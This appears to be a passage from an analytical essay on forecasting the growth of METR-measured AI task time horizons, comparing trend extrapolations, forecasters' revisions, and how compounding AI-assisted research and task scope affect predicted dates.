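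The last two rows of the table use Opus 4.6's measured horizon as the current level of the trend, so any error in that measurement carries fully into the forecast. If the measured horizon is one doubling too high, the forecast date is one doubling time too early. Starting from the refitted line instead carries over only part of the error, about 58% in the five-model series and 15% in the original long one. An analyst who starts from the measured horizon and also uses a slope refitted to it counts the same error twice, once in the starting level and once in the slope.

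At 131 days per doubling, the low end of Opus 4.6's interval (5.3 hours) gives a crossing date in November 2027, and the high end (66 hours) gives July 2026. The choice of fitting method also has a large effect. Using the same β for all models gives an estimate of 8 hours 20 minutes and a crossing date of 26 August 2027, which removes 69 of the 80 days that the level had contributed.

Suppose instead that Opus 4.5 lay exactly on the 131-day line. The line then gives 471 minutes for Opus 4.6's release date, and the official score is 0.61 doublings higher. A Bayesian update with the worked example's prior and scatter, and Opus 4.6's measurement error of 0.93 doublings, raises the line at that date by only 0.10 doublings, to about 8.4 hours. The update also shortens the doubling time to 128 days and moves the crossing date 27 days earlier, to 10 August 2027. In the table, the same measurement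 moved the crossing date by 190 days.

The trend line gives the date when a typical frontier model would reach the target. A model 0.4 doublings above the trend would get there about 50 days sooner. A forecast of when the first model will pass the target should allow for this scatter around the trend as a separate step, rather than building it into the starting level.

### METR's forecasts of the one-month horizon

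The one-month target comes from the original study, which METR summarized in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). In that study's sensitivity analysis, the full trend since 2019 would reach the target in mid-2029, and the trend for 2024 and 2025 would reach it in 2027 or earlier.

The formula gives much the same dates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025, 7.4 doublings short of the target. At 207 days per doubling, the trend reaches the target 4.2 years later, in May 2029. To reach it by the end of 2027, doublings had to average 140 days or less, close to the 143 days that Kwa and colleagues found for the 2024 models alone. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the choice of fitting window. Nine months later, one of the study's main authors, writing for METR, still stood by an extrapolation to 2030.

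By 20 November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues updated the series, horizons had reached about 40 hours, or a working week. A one-month horizon was then 2.06 doublings away. At the new doubling time of 3.6 months, which Faisal reports, it would arrive in early July 2027. Even if the doubling time returned to 207 days, it would arrive in January 2028. The old forecast of mid-2029 would require an average doubling time of about 460 days. METR changed the tasks between the two forecasts, but if the change shifted measured horizons by one doubling, the date would move by only four to seven months.

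### Two forecasters and one surprising model each

#### Cotra and Opus 4.6

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The best model then was Opus 4.5, at about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the longest would be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because the recent pace might be faster, and put the 20th percentile at 15 hours and the 80th at 40.

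About a month later, METR measured Opus 4.6's horizon and soon corrected the figure to 12 hours. Even if growth slowed to one doubling in the remaining 329 days of the year, the horizon would still reach 24 hours. In a March post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure them. To go from 12 hours to 100 in those 329 days, the horizon would have to double every 107 days on average.

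The revision rested on more than one data point. AI agents had already built a browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, projects that would take people weeks or months. Cotra also argued that long tasks are easier to divide than short ones. For example, several people can share a month-long software project more usefully than the work of fixing one failing test. An AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects by assigning the parts to copies of itself, and its horizon would then grow faster than exponentially. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

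Extending late November's 40 hours to 31 December at 110 days per doubling gives about 52 hours. Against that estimate, the January median was 1.1 doublings too low and the revised forecast of 100 hours was 0.9 doublings too high. The 40-hour figure came from models released before the November update, so the true end-of-year figure may be somewhat higher, which would favour the revision.

#### Greenblatt and GPT-5

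ryan_greenblatt's update in August 2025 went the other way. At the start of that year, a horizon of eight hours by August had seemed possible, because developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5 came in at 137 minutes. Comparing doubling times by year, ryan_greenblatt found that progress in 2025 had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but noted that the data also fitted a single jump with o3 followed by growth closer to the old pace. The forecast for the next two years was a doubling time of about 170 days, with horizons of two working weeks around the start of 2028.

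The estimated probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 fell from 25% to 15%. A reader asked why this wasn't an overreaction to one release, since OpenAI might have wanted a cheap model more than an impressive one.

Starting from GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes and doubling every 170 days gives about 16 hours in late November 2026, 1.3 doublings below the 40 hours that models had reached. About half of the shortfall came from the starting value, which METR later revised to 214 minutes. The rest came from the doubling time, because ryan_greenblatt had measured 135 days for 2025 but expected the pace to slow. Starting at 214 minutes and doubling every 135 days gives 41 hours.

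### What worked by November 2026

The table below gives forecasts for 24 November from several ways of updating, each applied to the models available in early February 2026. It compares each forecast to a horizon of 40 hours.

| Method | Forecast | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2019, from Opus 4.5 | 19 hours | −1.1 |
| Trend since 2023, from Opus 4.5 | 37 hours | −0.1 |
| Trend since 2023, after the Bayesian update on Opus 4.6 | 41 hours | 0.0 |
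| Trend since 2023, restarted from Opus 4.6 | 56 hours | +0.5 |
| 102-day doubling time, from Opus 4.6 | 87 hours | +1.1 |
| Trend since 2024, from Opus 4.5 | 93 hours | +1.2 |
| 49-day doubling time, from Opus 4.6 | about 750 hours | +4.2 |

Relying on the long-run trend made the forecasts less accurate, and so did relying on the newest model. The 49-day doubling time, calculated from only two models, caused much larger errors. The best forecasts used a fairly recent window and gave the newest result little weight. The near-perfect 41-hour forecast was partly luck, since "about a working week" is a rough measurement.

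Starting from Opus 4.5, the trend since 2024 reaches 40 hours on 10 August 2026, the trend since 2023 on 10 December 2026 and the trend since 2019 on 17 June 2027. Models had reached that level by 20 November 2026 at the latest, so the forecast from the 2023 trend was at least 20 days late and the forecast from the 2019 trend at least 209 days late.

#### Todd's scoring of other forecasts

Like the long-run trend, most other AI forecasts underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, predicted some of the slowest progress. AI researchers did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic.

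Most forecasters on the panel Todd joined in August 2025 expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April. Todd had predicted six hours, and his prediction still looked on track in October. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

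Todd explained that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts assumed something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. ryan_greenblatt's 170-day doubling time was a similar compromise, close to the 164 days that come from averaging the slopes for doubling every 210 days and every 135 days.

But a compromise isn't always too slow. Averaging the slopes of METR's trends since 2019 and since 2024 gives a doubling time of 122 days. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 at that rate gives a time horizon of about 42 hours in late November 2026. The compromise worked here because one trend was too fast and the other too slow, whereas in 2025 even the faster estimate wasn't too fast.

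Todd's record also includes errors in the other direction. Todd's median forecast for the AI companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which is probably too high, though the likely result is still within the forecast's interval. The scenario *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, but events had moved at only 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted.

#### One period is a weak test

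These forecasts concern the same companies and many of the same models, so their errors are closely related. A burst of progress makes dozens of cautious forecasts wrong at once, and counting each as a separate failure exaggerates the evidence against caution. Growth also happened to be faster in this period. If developers had run short of computing power in early 2026, the cautious forecasts would have done better.

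If forecasts of this kind have an error with a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings, a horizon of 40 hours is about 2.5 times as likely under the trend since 2023 as under the trend since 2019, and about three times as likely as under the trend since 2024. By this rough calculation, the November result alone is enough to prefer the trend since 2023, but not to establish 2023 as the right starting year for the next forecast.

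The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted for 2026 or 2027 could still come. If it does, a forecaster whose only lesson from 2026 was to use the faster trend will forecast dates that are too early.

### If the acceleration compounds

The formula assumes a constant doubling time. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, cited METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Cotra wrote that if AI keeps speeding up its own development in a self-reinforcing way, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

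The argument first estimates how much AI must be helping researchers:

1. Progress depends on training compute and on better algorithms. AI can speed up the algorithms without adding compute, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithmic progress to go perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. These factors are correct if algorithms previously contributed between half and two thirds of progress. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra used a factor of 2 to 3.
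2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter about equally and combine in a Cobb–Douglas formula, a standard economic model in which output is proportional here to √(labour × compute). With compute unchanged, algorithmic progress goes 2 to 3 times as fast only if effective labour rises by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
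3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Sustaining the new pace therefore takes a growing amount of help from AI, and Cotra put the current boost to labour at perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimated about twelvefold.

For the acceleration to compound, better models must then keep increasing this boost faster than new ideas become harder to find, and experiments must not become a tighter bottleneck. Under Cotra's formula, raising the boost from tenfold to twentyfold makes algorithmic progress only 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress speeds up by less.

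The boost depends heavily on METR's estimate of the speedup, which could be nearer 1.3 than 2. If algorithms contributed half of earlier progress and AI caused the whole speedup, a factor of 2 implies that labour became nine times as effective, while 1.3 implies only 2.6 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The staff estimates offer limited support for the higher figure, because people can misjudge how much faster a tool makes them. Cotra described the tenfold figure as very uncertain.

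Some forecasters updated quickly on the same evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Before METR's assessment, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put only a 50% chance on reaching it before 2029.

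Compounding hardly affects the forecast date for a one-month horizon (167 working hours), because that target is so close. If the next doubling takes 110 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon grows from 40 to 167 hours in about 215 days, compared with 227 at a constant pace. For a horizon of 125 working years, the wait falls from 3.8 years to 2.2. The next few models METR measures will therefore provide little evidence about whether progress is compounding, although distant forecasts depend heavily on it. In one timelines model that METR discussed, changing a single parameter for how quickly doublings get easier or harder can move the forecast arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

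### A date for which tasks?

A crossing date applies only to the kind of task in the test suite, and other kinds of work can be many doublings behind. When METR applied its method to visual computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Month-long targets are also harder to forecast, because METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. Reasonable ways of adding longer tasks could therefore give different trends.

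Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that the same gap exists inside AI companies. Naam used scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate METR-style horizons and compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on their own research work. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for comparable models and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may arise because the horizons were estimated indirectly, and part because the companies define tasks and success differently.

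A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the same factor applied at 50% success, and if horizons on internal research work also doubled every 110 days, those horizons would reach one month about 18 months after METR's, in early 2029 instead of July 2027. Naam doubts that they grow that fast. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly than METR's trend. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the slower growth continues, the delay will be much longer than 18 months.
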